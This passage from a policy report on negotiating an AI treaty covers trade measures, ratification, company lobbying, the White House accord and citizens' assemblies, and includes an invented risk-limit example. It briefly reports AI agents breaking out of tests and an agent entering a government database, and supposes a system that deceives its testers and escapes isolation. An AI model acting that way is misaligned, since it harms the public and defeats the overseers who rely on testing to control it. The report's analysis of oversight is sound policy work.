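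### Trade measures against countries outside

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used trade restrictions to make staying out expensive. Its parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and exports to those countries from 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could escape the bans by showing that it met the same limits. This exemption made the bans easier to defend as environmental protection, since they punished countries for failing to meet the limits rather than for refusing to sign.

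The parties to the Montreal Protocol also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because a finished board carries no trace of the solvent. Financial help, as well as penalties, gave countries a reason to join. China and India joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching.

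The same three categories exist for AI. Chips correspond to the chemicals and are the easiest to control. A model sold as a service corresponds to the refrigerator. Customs officers never see it, but regulators can require the seller to hold a licence. A drug or a bridge designed with AI corresponds to the circuit board, and a ban on such goods would fail for the same reason.

Trade measures work best when the members' market is much larger than the outsider's. The ozone treaty had this advantage because the United States and the European Community joined early. If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty, the members would be threatening the main supplier of the models and chips they use, and the US government could retaliate with tariffs on unrelated goods. Trade measures could deter a middle-sized country from hosting data centres for companies that want to avoid the limits, but they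 are unlikely to bring in the United States, which already has most of the data centres.

### Many members or strong duties?

Negotiators can weaken a treaty to attract a reluctant power, or keep it strong and go ahead without that power. A rough calculation shows when weakening it makes sense. Suppose a strict treaty would cut dangerous AI development by 80 per cent in the countries that join, and a weak one by 20 per cent. If the United States and China accounted for 90 per cent of such development and would never join the strict treaty, that treaty would cut the world total by at most 8 per cent. The weak treaty would cut it by 20 per cent if every country joined.

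- The strict treaty cuts the world total by 8 per cent (80 per cent of 10).
- The weak treaty cuts it by 20 per cent if both powers join, but by only 2 per cent if neither does.

The weak treaty is better only if the chance that both join exceeds one in three, because 2 + (18 × ⅓) = 8. The strict treaty may be worth less than 8 if companies move their work to countries outside it. These numbers are invented, but the same comparison applies to any such bargain. Negotiators should ask how likely the reluctant power is to ratify, not only whether it likes the new wording. In the Council of Europe talks, governments narrowed the text and obtained an American signature but no ratification. In Geneva, the majority gave up the word "negotiate" and received no commitment.

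A treaty needs broad support in the US Senate, where the two-thirds rule lets 34 senators block it if all 100 vote. In theory, those 34 could come from the 17 least populous states, which have about 7 per cent of the country's people, though those states disagree about too much for this to happen. The Senate approved the 1963 test ban by 80 votes to 19 after the president had campaigned for it. In 1999 it rejected the comprehensive test ban, with only 48 senators in favour.

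A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement. Such an agreement is binding in international law, but a later president can withdraw just as easily. This would suit an incident channel but is a poor basis for limits on frontier AI, because other countries would give up projects for years in return for a promise that might last only until the next election. Limits on private companies would probably require a new law anyway, so a treaty's supporters will need Congress whichever form they choose.

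### What each route costs in representation

Every way round a refusal takes influence from someone.

| Route | Who gains influence | Who loses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds vote | Small states, whose votes count equally | The outvoted states, and people in populous countries |
| New forum | The states that convene it | States that stay away, and those too poor to staff a second set of talks |
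| Small group first | The founding members | Later members, who join a finished text |
| US–China core | Two governments | Nearly four-fifths of the world's people |
| Threshold based on computing power | States with many chips | States with none, which cannot affect when the treaty starts |
| Trade measures | The members with the largest markets | Countries shut out of trade, above all those too poor to meet the standards |

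Countries with the least influence in a US–China core are still affected by AI. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. At a forum in New York that day, Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, said the effects of autonomous weapons would reach beyond "a few technologically advanced states", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). He also wanted assurance that restraint would not harm states' legitimate security interests, which a government outside the core could not check for itself.

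Founding states could return some of this influence later by committing in the treaty to a full review once 40 countries had joined. Every party could propose changes at the review, and a two-thirds vote would decide them. The United States and China would accept that only if each could refuse any change to the limit on its own training runs. Other members could still decide by vote how to share the treaty's benefits, who sits on its expert bodies and what the public may see.

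## Can a treaty process keep up with AI and resist company influence?

Governments have taken from five months to almost 24 years to bring a major treaty from mandate to entry into force. A treaty can include faster ways to update its limits, but most of these methods give parliaments less say and move decisions into small technical meetings, where companies are often well represented.

### How long treaties take

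The table starts from the decision that opened formal talks, so it leaves out earlier years of discussion.

| Treaty | Talks opened | Time to adoption | Adoption to entry into force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear accident notification | May 1986 | 4 months | 1 month |
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | 11 months | 17 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | June 2022 | 23 months | Not in force after 30 months |
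| Tobacco control | May 1999 | 4 years | 21 months |
| High Seas Treaty | December 2017 | 5½ years | 31 months |
| Law of the sea | December 1970 | 11 years | 12½ years |

Experts wrote the nuclear accident treaty in about four weeks in the summer of 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster that April, and it needed only three states to take effect. But it places few duties on governments, which mainly have to warn others when radiation may cross a border. Governments could probably agree on a duty to report AI incidents as quickly after a similar shock. Limits on AI training would burden governments and companies far more, so agreeing on them would probably take longer.

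In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that AI models had gone from hardly being able to program to writing most of the big developers' code in four years. The tobacco treaty's negotiators also took four years just to agree on a text.

Governments can save some time by preparing early. IISD reports that in April 2025, nine months before the High Seas Treaty took effect, a commission began preparing for the first meeting of the treaty's parties. That meeting will still open almost a year after the treaty took effect.

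### Ways to shorten the delay

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, if the text allows it or the negotiating states agree. This removes the wait for ratification, but a government can take on duties its parliament has never approved. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos under the Energy Charter Treaty, which Russia had signed but its parliament never ratified. An AI treaty could limit provisional application to incident reports and end it after two years in any country whose parliament had not approved the treaty.

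Drafters can also put general duties in the main articles and the numbers in a technical annex that is easier to amend. The 1974 treaty on safety at sea does this. Its 1960 predecessor required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment, and no amendment adopted under that rule took effect. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) therefore devised "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object first.

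Governments adopt an amendment to the ship safety annex by a two-thirds vote. They then have at least a year to object. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors account for at least half of the world's merchant shipping tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party except those that objected. Changes to the main articles bind only the states that accept them, according to the treaty text on i-law, a legal database.

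Tacit acceptance is faster than ratification but still slow compared with AI development. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments agreed that November to write new security rules for ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and these took effect in July 2004. The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure is quicker because it binds even parties that object.

Drafters would have to be careful about copying the tonnage test. If parties with half the world's computing power could stop an amendment, the United States could do so alone. A test based only on the number of objecting countries would avoid this, though the United States might then refuse to join.

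Parliaments lose their vote under tacit acceptance, because a government can commit its country by staying silent. The public may not hear of an amendment until it is law. National laws could reduce this problem by requiring ministers to send every amendment to parliament at the start of the objection period. If that period lasts a year, parliament has time to hold a hearing.

Review clauses leave parliaments with more control, but they guarantee only that the parties will meet. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years, and the 2015 and 2022 reviews both ended without an agreed outcome. An AI treaty could instead schedule changes that take effect by default, such as a training limit that falls by a third each year unless the parties vote to stop the reductions. Parliaments would approve the schedule when they ratified the treaty, but they would be guessing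 about technology several years ahead.

The fastest method is to let a smaller body decide. Under the UN's 1961 drug treaty, a commission of 53 governments can vote to control a new substance on the World Health Organization's recommendation. The decision binds each party as soon as that party receives notice, so governments must restrict the drug at home whether or not their parliaments agree.

The European Union's AI Act has a better safeguard. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than a set amount of computing power. The European Commission can change that threshold, but the European Parliament or the member governments can block the change within three months. An AI treaty could give national parliaments a similar right, so that a change would fail if, say, a third of them objected.

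Finke discusses a council of AI safety experts that would have to approve any loosening of a treaty's limits. Governments might reject the council's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe, so he also considers giving it narrower questions. The parties could list technical problems in advance, as mathematicians have done with prize problems, and the council would judge whether researchers had solved them. This would give the experts less discretion and make their decisions easier for outsiders to check.

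Companies would still try to influence these procedures. Finke expects them to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing a limit, whether or not the danger had fallen, and to lobby hardest around renewal dates. Shipping has a similar problem. InfluenceMap, a research group, found in 2017 that 31 per cent of the countries at a recent meeting of the International Maritime Organization's environment committee had business representatives on their delegations.

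### Why negotiators need the companies

Negotiators setting a training limit need to know how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous system and how well existing safeguards work. Developers have most of that information, and nobody else can test an unreleased model without their permission.

Even the US government relies on AI companies' goodwill. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that lets companies voluntarily give officials access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the voluntary version, according to Newsday. A small country with no AI developers would have even less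 power to insist on access.

Governments also struggle to hire people who understand frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to test advanced models and thinks it would probably need industry money to attract good staff and pay for computing power. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, doubts that officials can judge whether a model is safe to release and would rather have competitors test it for a week or two. Both men run or advise companies that such tests would affect, but the shortage of government expertise they describe is real.

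### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Companies and their leaders spent heavily to shape national rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a federal policy that would override state AI laws. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. This spending could also affect a treaty, because 34 senators can block US ratification.

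Several companies changed their public positions after AI agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing progress in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

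Other leaders disagreed. The table draws mainly on Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

| Leader | View of a slowdown | Preferred oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, Anthropic | For | Legislation, then international coordination |
| Altman, OpenAI | For slower progress, without a stop | Mandatory national rules and compatible international ones |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For, with details to settle | A standards body, probably funded by industry |
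| Musk, xAI | For | Competitors test one another's models |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | Broad representation of countries, fields and academia |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against a coordinated one | Each company takes responsibility for its own models |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | Market forces, with no new laws |

None of these positions is a call for a binding treaty. OpenAI came closest when it promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

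Amodei's argument supports a treaty more strongly than he seems to think. He thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months. On those figures, democracies could not gain even one extra year without China's agreement or a longer lead. Amodei would pursue both by seeking coordination with China and keeping export controls on chips.

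Critics questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown could protect that lead. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

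Companies' actions are better evidence than their motives. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Anthropic had outside evaluators at work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). That essay also proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with limits on how fast AI can improve itself. These steps burden the companies, but they can reverse the voluntary ones whenever competition makes them too hard to sustain.

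### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour during training and use.
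2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". He also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Earlier that day, he had promised that the government would not limit AI development.

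The outside auditor is a useful addition, and a treaty could adopt the same four layers. However, the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to share the findings with a government or the public. Two weeks later, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported on the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. The campaign's supporters had no part in the accord.

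### The tobacco treaty's answer

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires parties to protect their health policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 start from the principle that the industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. They advise officials to meet companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, and in public where possible. They also advise governments to keep industry employees off their delegations and reject non-binding agreements with the industry. An accord like the one at the White House would go against that last recommendation.

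The Philippines put much of this into practice in 2010, with rules that restrict officials' contact with tobacco companies. Yet an older law still gives the industry a seat on the government committee that oversees tobacco regulation. Article 5.3 applies only "in accordance with national law", so such exceptions can remain.

Companies also found ways around the rule. Internal Philip Morris International documents that Reuters published in 2017 describe a campaign to weaken the treaty, partly by getting more delegates from outside health ministries into treaty meetings. Trade and finance officials were more likely to sympathise with the industry, so the company could gain influence without placing its own employees on delegations.

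Excluding industry from treaty meetings can also exclude the public. In 2014 and 2016, the parties to the tobacco control treaty closed their meetings to the public, largely because tobacco representatives had been sitting in the public gallery. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring visitors to declare who pays them and by streaming open sessions online.

### Why excluding AI companies would be harder

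Outsiders may be unable to test the most dangerous AI system because its developer may not have released it, whereas anyone can buy a cigarette and test it in a laboratory. Governments also want AI for hospitals and armies, while health ministries want people to stop smoking. The AI industry is also harder to define than the tobacco industry, since chip makers, cloud providers and investors all profit from AI, and companies fund much of the academic research.

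Companies' interests sometimes match the public's. A developer that wants to spend more on safety may welcome a rule that makes its competitors do the same. Companies can also tell negotiators when a proposed test would not work, as engineers on the ozone treaty's technology panel did for chemicals. And because companies disagree, negotiators can ask Anthropic's engineers to check a claim by Meta, or vice versa.

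This is a good reason to hear from companies, but a weaker reason to let them help write the text. Competitors can still share an interest in low penalties, or in safety requirements that only a large company can afford. Negotiators could question company experts in recorded sessions, then exclude them from the bargaining over the wording.

### Limits on company influence

Everyone who advises the negotiators, including members of national delegations, could publish their employers, research grants and shareholdings for the previous five years. Shareholdings matter especially in AI because many researchers are paid partly in shares and may keep them after moving to a university or government. The declarations should also cover job offers, since an official who expects to join a company has much the same conflict of interest as one who has just left it.

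A cap on company seats should cover people who depend on company funding as well as company employees. A cap of one in ten would allow the UN AI Panel's four members from large US technology companies, but the company share would be higher if it included academics whose laboratories depend on company grants. The cap should also cover trade associations, because companies could otherwise speak through them.

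Industry can help pay for oversight without controlling it. Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers and relies on fees from the firms it regulates. Under an AI treaty, governments could charge companies a compulsory fee based on computing power and put the money into a common fund. A company could not threaten to withdraw its funding after a critical report. But US companies would pay most of the money, and the US government could stop the payments. The UN limits any country's share of its regular budget to 22 per cent, and a similar limit would help the fund survive the loss of one contributor.

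Independent access to models would do most to reduce negotiators' dependence on the companies. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would examine training as well as finished models. OpenAI has made the same commitment. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company can end one just when the evaluators find something serious.

A treaty could commit each party to requiring this access by law. The treaty body would choose and pay the evaluators, who could report a danger to it without the company's approval. The EU's AI Act goes part of the way by letting the Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. With their own evaluators, negotiators could learn what a company's models can do without involving the company in drafting.

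## How can citizens' judgements and expert evidence be combined in one negotiation?

The simplest way to include both citizens and experts in treaty talks is to divide the work. Experts estimate what may happen, citizens judge which risks and trade-offs are acceptable, and states decide and answer for the decision. In practice, the groups need to exchange questions several times, and governments need to say beforehand what they will do with the citizens' advice.

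### Who does what

Suppose negotiators are writing a rule on when a company may train a powerful AI system. Experts can estimate how likely a serious accident is with and without a given safeguard, but they have no special authority on whether faster medical research is worth the risk. A citizens' assembly drawn by lottery can weigh that question after hearing the evidence, but its members are unelected and, unlike governments, cannot make a country comply. Voters or parliaments can also hold at least some governments responsible.

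*Understanding Risk* (1996), by a committee of the US National Research Council, argues for involving both citizens and experts. The committee studied hazards such as toxic chemicals and nuclear waste, and argued that science alone can never settle a decision about risk. For example, analysis cannot determine whether a 30 per cent lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15 per cent risk for two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, so the choice is about fairness.

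The committee recommended this effort only for the few decisions where people disagree about the evidence, fairness or basic goals. A treaty on frontier AI would involve all three kinds of disagreement. By contrast, most people are content to leave airline safety to specialists.

### Why facts and values are hard to separate

One objection is that experts make value judgements while establishing the facts. A study of drunk driving that looks only at drivers draws attention away from the design of cars and roads. A standard statistical test starts by assuming that an activity is harmless, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. A panel on AI would have to decide what counts as a severe incident before it could estimate anything. If it counted only deaths, it might exclude an incident in which an AI system wiped out a country's bank records.

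Citizens' values also depend on what they believe about the facts. People may accept a risk because they think there is no affordable way to reduce it, then change their minds when an engineer describes one.

The National Research Council committee therefore rejected having experts finish their analysis and then hand it to the public. Its example was a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, where test burns meant to reduce uncertainty increased the controversy. Some residents feared that after so much spending on construction and testing, the government could no longer refuse permission, whatever the tests found. A government would face the same suspicion if it assessed an AI system only after a company had spent billions on training it.

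The committee's remedy was to alternate repeatedly between discussion and analysis, with each shaping the other. A Florida power company used this method to choose a site for a power station. Its staff and an outside environmental group set the criteria, consultants applied them, and the group revised the criteria over five rounds until six sites remained. However, the National Academies acknowledge that many of their examples were not carefully evaluated, so the case for the method rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

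Davies describes a small trial of such an exchange on AI, in which a People's Panel followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom for four days, questioned experts who had attended it and wrote recommendations. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a larger version among its options, in which regional citizens' panels would contribute to scientific reports before a summit. Neither version gives citizens a formal role in negotiating a treaty.

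### The French convention

France tested combining citizens and experts on a much larger scale. After the Yellow Vest protests, provoked partly by a planned rise in the carbon tax, President Emmanuel Macron announced a Citizens' Convention on Climate. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, met from October 2019 to June 2020 to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), who were part of a team of 30 researchers that observed the convention, reported on it in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*.

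Nineteen technical advisers commented on the members' ideas, and six legal advisers turned them into draft legislation. Giraudet and colleagues knew of no earlier assembly with such legal support. The members approved 149 proposals, and the observers concluded that the ideas were still largely the members' own. In a survey of 63 members, only 16 said the advisers had proposed measures the members had not thought of. The members also refused to discuss the carbon tax, although the organisers had put it on the agenda.

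The experts were less helpful on the central question of whether the proposals would meet the target. They rated the effect of most measures on emissions as high, medium or low, but members received the ratings only days before the final vote, and nobody estimated the combined effect. The government later calculated that its version of the package would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target. If the experts had produced even a rough total halfway through, members could have added measures or tightened the ones they had.

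Members also heard some views at much greater length than others. In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, Courant (2021) recalls that an environment ministry official had 50 minutes to address the whole assembly, while a speaker from a think tank that favours shrinking the economy had five.

Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or to the government for action. A week after the final session he accepted 146 of them and rejected three, which called for a dividend tax, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers then rewrote many of the accepted proposals before they reached parliament.

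How many of the citizens' proposals France adopted is still disputed. Courant counted 10 per cent as accepted unchanged, 37 per cent as modified and 53 per cent as rejected. In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found that the government had implemented 20 per cent as written and another 51 per cent in modified form. Courant was writing before parliament had passed the main law, which probably explains part of the gap. The two counts may also have used different standards for how much a proposal could change and still be considered the citizens' own.

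The convention may not have caused all the policies in the higher count, since the government may have planned some of them anyway. But Averchenkova and colleagues found that several had not been part of the political debate before. Climate assemblies in general have rarely led to more ambitious policy, according to research in a dissertation by Pfeffer (2026).

### What the broken promise did to trust

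In February 2021 the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. They gave the potential of citizens' assemblies to improve democracy an average of 7.6, so their disappointment was mainly with the government. About 20 members lowered the government's average by giving zero to almost everything it had done, including measures it had followed closely.

The wider public was suspicious too. In an autumn 2020 survey, 74 per cent of those who had heard of the convention doubted that its members were representative. Yet more than 65 per cent of all respondents supported each measure proposed for a referendum. These surveys cannot show whether the convention changed trust in the government, because nobody knows what people would have thought without it.

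An experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, asked 3,102 people in the Flemish part of Belgium to read an invented news story about transport policy. In some versions the government consulted a citizens' assembly and adopted all, half or none of its advice, and in others it decided without an assembly. The table compares people's responses, on seven-point scales, when the government adopted all or none of the advice with their responses when it held no assembly.

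| What people rated | All advice adopted | No advice adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| General trust in the government | No clear effect | −0.24 |

Adopting one of two recommendations also seemed to leave people slightly less satisfied than if there had been no assembly. This is discouraging because treaty negotiators are unlikely to adopt everything an assembly wants. However, the participants were reacting to a short story about a single issue, and the experiment did not test whether a government can reduce dissatisfaction by giving good reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

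### What to promise beforehand

Macron's promise covered decisions that were not his alone to make. Parliament had to pass the laws, and he could not get enough support there for a referendum on the constitution. Berghmans (2024) calls the mandate ambiguous and notes that some filtering was arguably right. Elected representatives should be able to reject proposals they think would do harm.

The chair of treaty talks has even less control over the result than a president does, and cannot promise that 193 governments will adopt anything. But if states include the duty in the negotiating mandate, the chair can promise a written answer by a fixed date. Giraudet and colleagues similarly recommend that a government commit in advance to how it will respond.

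Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of eastern Belgium, has required its politicians to respond to citizens' recommendations since 2019. A permanent council of 24 citizens chooses subjects for temporary citizens' panels, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026). Clarenne writes in *The German-language citizens' dialogue from a legal perspective* that the regional parliament must debate each recommendation and give an opinion on it. The citizens have no power to decide, but according to Niessen and Reuchamps, parliament or the government is supposed to act on a recommendation unless the parliamentary committee and the minister give reasons against it.

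Treaty talks would need a simpler version. If 193 states each answered 30 recommendations, they would write 5,790 replies. The chair could instead draft one answer to each recommendation for all states to approve, and any state that disagreed could add its own. Each answer would accept the recommendation, reject it, or change it and give the new wording. If states rejected a recommendation on factual grounds, the scientific panel would check the claim.

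The assembly could make this easier by writing fewer recommendations than the French convention did and making them specific. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government responded better to detailed proposals. It also preferred incentives to regulation, so governments may resist an assembly that wants strict limits on AI.

### An invented example of a risk limit

All the numbers in this example are invented. Negotiators ask a scientific panel to estimate the yearly chance that AI causes a severe incident, defined as one that kills at least 1,000 people or does at least $10 billion of damage. The estimate covers the world's ten frontier AI systems combined, with their existing safeguards. The panel members' estimates range from 0.1 to 2 per cent. A citizens' assembly studies the evidence and decides that it would accept a yearly chance of at most 0.1 per cent.

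The difference between the experts looks small for a single year, but it grows. The chance of at least one severe incident in ten years would be:

- 1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1 per cent on the lowest estimate
- 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 per cent on the highest

A treaty could not simply forbid a yearly chance above 0.1 per cent, because no inspector can measure it. Negotiators would have to turn the limit into conditions for a licence. They ask the panel how much each available safeguard would help. The panel estimates that isolating systems from outside networks during testing would cut the risk by 80 per cent, independent tests before release by half, and better protection against theft by half. If the three work independently, together they leave a twentieth of the risk:

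0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

The conditions for a licence now depend on whose estimate the negotiators use.

| Estimate used | Yearly chance now | Safeguards required | Yearly chance afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 0.1% | No new ones | 0.1% |
| Middle (geometric mean) | 0.45% | Isolation | 0.09% |
| Highest | 2% | Isolation, independent tests and protection against theft | 0.1% |

The geometric mean is the square root of 0.1 × 2. An ordinary average of the same two numbers is 1.05 per cent, a level at which the treaty would require all three safeguards. The choice of which average to use, which looks purely technical, would therefore determine how strict the treaty is.

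The negotiators should go back to the assembly and ask how sure its members want to be that a limit is met, because that is a question of values. Suppose the members prefer to rely on the highest risk estimate. The treaty could then let governments license a frontier AI system only if the developer isolates it during testing, lets independent evaluators test it before release and protects it against theft. It would also cap the number of licences at ten because, by that estimate, an eleventh system would push the total risk above the limit.

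Using the highest estimate gives the most worried expert a lot of power. One panel member who put the chance at 20 per cent could block every licence, since the three safeguards would reduce that figure only to 1 per cent. The treaty could avoid this by using the highest estimate that at least a quarter of the panel supports. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The real risk would be higher if a system clever enough to deceive its testers could also escape isolation, which is possible.

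The assembly may be divided as well. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) distinguishes consensus, where members collectively support a conclusion, from consent, where some support it and others only accept it, and from division. Negotiators need to know which of these the 0.1 per cent figure reflects. If 55 members chose it and 45 would have accepted 1 per cent, states would have more reason to consider a looser rule.

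### When the experts still disagree

The National Research Council committee describes a case that could serve as a model. In 1992 and 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency negotiated with interested groups over limits on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. The negotiators knew too little about the quality of untreated water to be confident in any limit. So they agreed on a provisional limit, required large water suppliers to collect the missing data, and planned to reconsider the limit a few years later.

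Under an AI treaty, governments could likewise issue one-year licences with all three safeguards and require companies to report test failures and near misses. The panel would then revise its estimates before the licences came up for renewal.

Near misses matter because years without a disaster would tell the panel very little. Suppose the parties begin by treating the yearly chances of 0.1 and 2 per cent as equally plausible. After ten years without a severe incident, the probability that the higher figure is right would still be:

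0.98^10 ÷ (0.98^10 + 0.999^10) ≈ 45 per cent

Even if a company could point to a decade of safety, the experts would have almost as much reason to disagree as they did at the start. If a system repeatedly escaped from isolation without causing harm, that would be much stronger evidence.

### A twelve-month process

States could fit these steps into the year that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed for a common framework on AI risks. Most of the steps have precedents, but combining them in one treaty negotiation would be new.

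| Month | Step | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | States adopt a mandate with a deadline, a voting rule and a duty to answer the assembly | Mandates are routine; **untested** with a duty to answer citizens |
| 2 | Citizens, experts and diplomats agree on the questions; organisers draw the assembly | California took public input on its environmental priorities from 1992; **untested** in treaty talks |
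| 3 | The panel publishes its evidence report, with dissents | The UN AI Panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half |
| 4 | The assembly studies the report and questions its authors | The Global Assembly on climate in 2021; the People's Panel on AI in 2023 |
| 5 | The assembly sends questions back, and the panel revises its estimates | The Florida power station; **untested** in treaty talks |
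| 6 | The assembly votes on acceptable risks and up to 30 recommendations | The French convention |
| 7 | States and a few outsiders write a first draft | The disability rights convention |
| 8 | States publish the draft and answer each recommendation in writing | Ostbelgien; **untested** among states |
| 9 | The assembly assesses the answers, and the panel checks whether the draft would meet the risk limit | French members assessed their government's response; **untested** in treaty talks |
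| 10 | States negotiate the disputed articles | Routine |
| 11 | National parliaments hold hearings on the near-final text | **Untested** as a step that many countries take together |
| 12 | States adopt the treaty, by vote if consensus fails | The landmine ban's rules allowed a vote |

States answer in month 8, before adoption, because they can still change the draft then.

The timetable is tight. The French convention finished four months late because of a transport strike and the pandemic, and its cost rose from €4.5 million to €6.7 million. Its organisers needed two months to recruit members in just one country. A worldwide assembly would need local organisers before the mandate was adopted, so someone would have to pay for them before knowing whether the talks would happen.

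Negotiators who fell behind would be tempted to skip month 5, because the talks could formally continue without it. That would repeat the French mistake of giving citizens figures they had no time to use. Reducing the number of questions would be safer. The mandate should also let states continue if the assembly is late, using whatever recommendations it has finished. Otherwise, a government that opposed the treaty could delay the talks by withholding money from the assembly.

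In an emergency, states might have weeks instead of months, and could replace the assembly with a quicker and larger consultation. *Public participation in crisis policymaking* describes one in which 30,000 Dutch people advised their government on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. Negotiators could learn from such a consultation which trade-offs people prefer, but participants would have less chance to question the experts.

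### Two more ambitious plans

Two campaigns want citizens to do more than advise. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, led by Rufo Guerreschi, proposed in 2024 that willing states convene a constituent assembly to write the treaty. The assembly would be modelled on the 1787 convention that drafted the US constitution. Citizens would directly elect 20 per cent of the delegates, and organisers would draw another 5 per cent by lot. Votes would be weighted by population, and also by GDP until nearly everyone could read and had internet access.

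In an assembly of 200, that would mean 40 elected delegates and 10 drawn by lot, leaving 150 for governments or others to choose. The ten would have real votes, but would bargain against professionals instead of deliberating with other citizens. The initiative says it wants to make the most of expertise, but does not set out a separate stage for gathering evidence.

The American precedent is also weaker than the initiative suggests. The delegates of 1787 met in secret, and each state had one vote regardless of its population or wealth. They came from states that already had a common congress and had recently fought a war on the same side.

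The United States and China could join the initiative at any time, but neither could participate until both had joined. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposes attracting early members by giving the first seven states temporary economic and political advantages, which later members might resent.

In *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, One Project, a US group that campaigns for economic democracy, proposes a permanent Global AI Assembly. Citizens' assemblies would set the goals and red lines, and a technical body answerable to them would write enforceable standards. The institution would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency but take its direction from citizens.

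| Question | Twelve-month process | Constituent assembly | Global AI Assembly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What do citizens do? | Advise on acceptable risk and receive written answers | Elect some delegates; a few more sit by lot | Set goals and red lines |
| What do experts do? | Estimate risks and check the draft | Advise | Write the standards |
| Who decides? | States | Delegates, by weighted majority | Citizens' assemblies, on goals |
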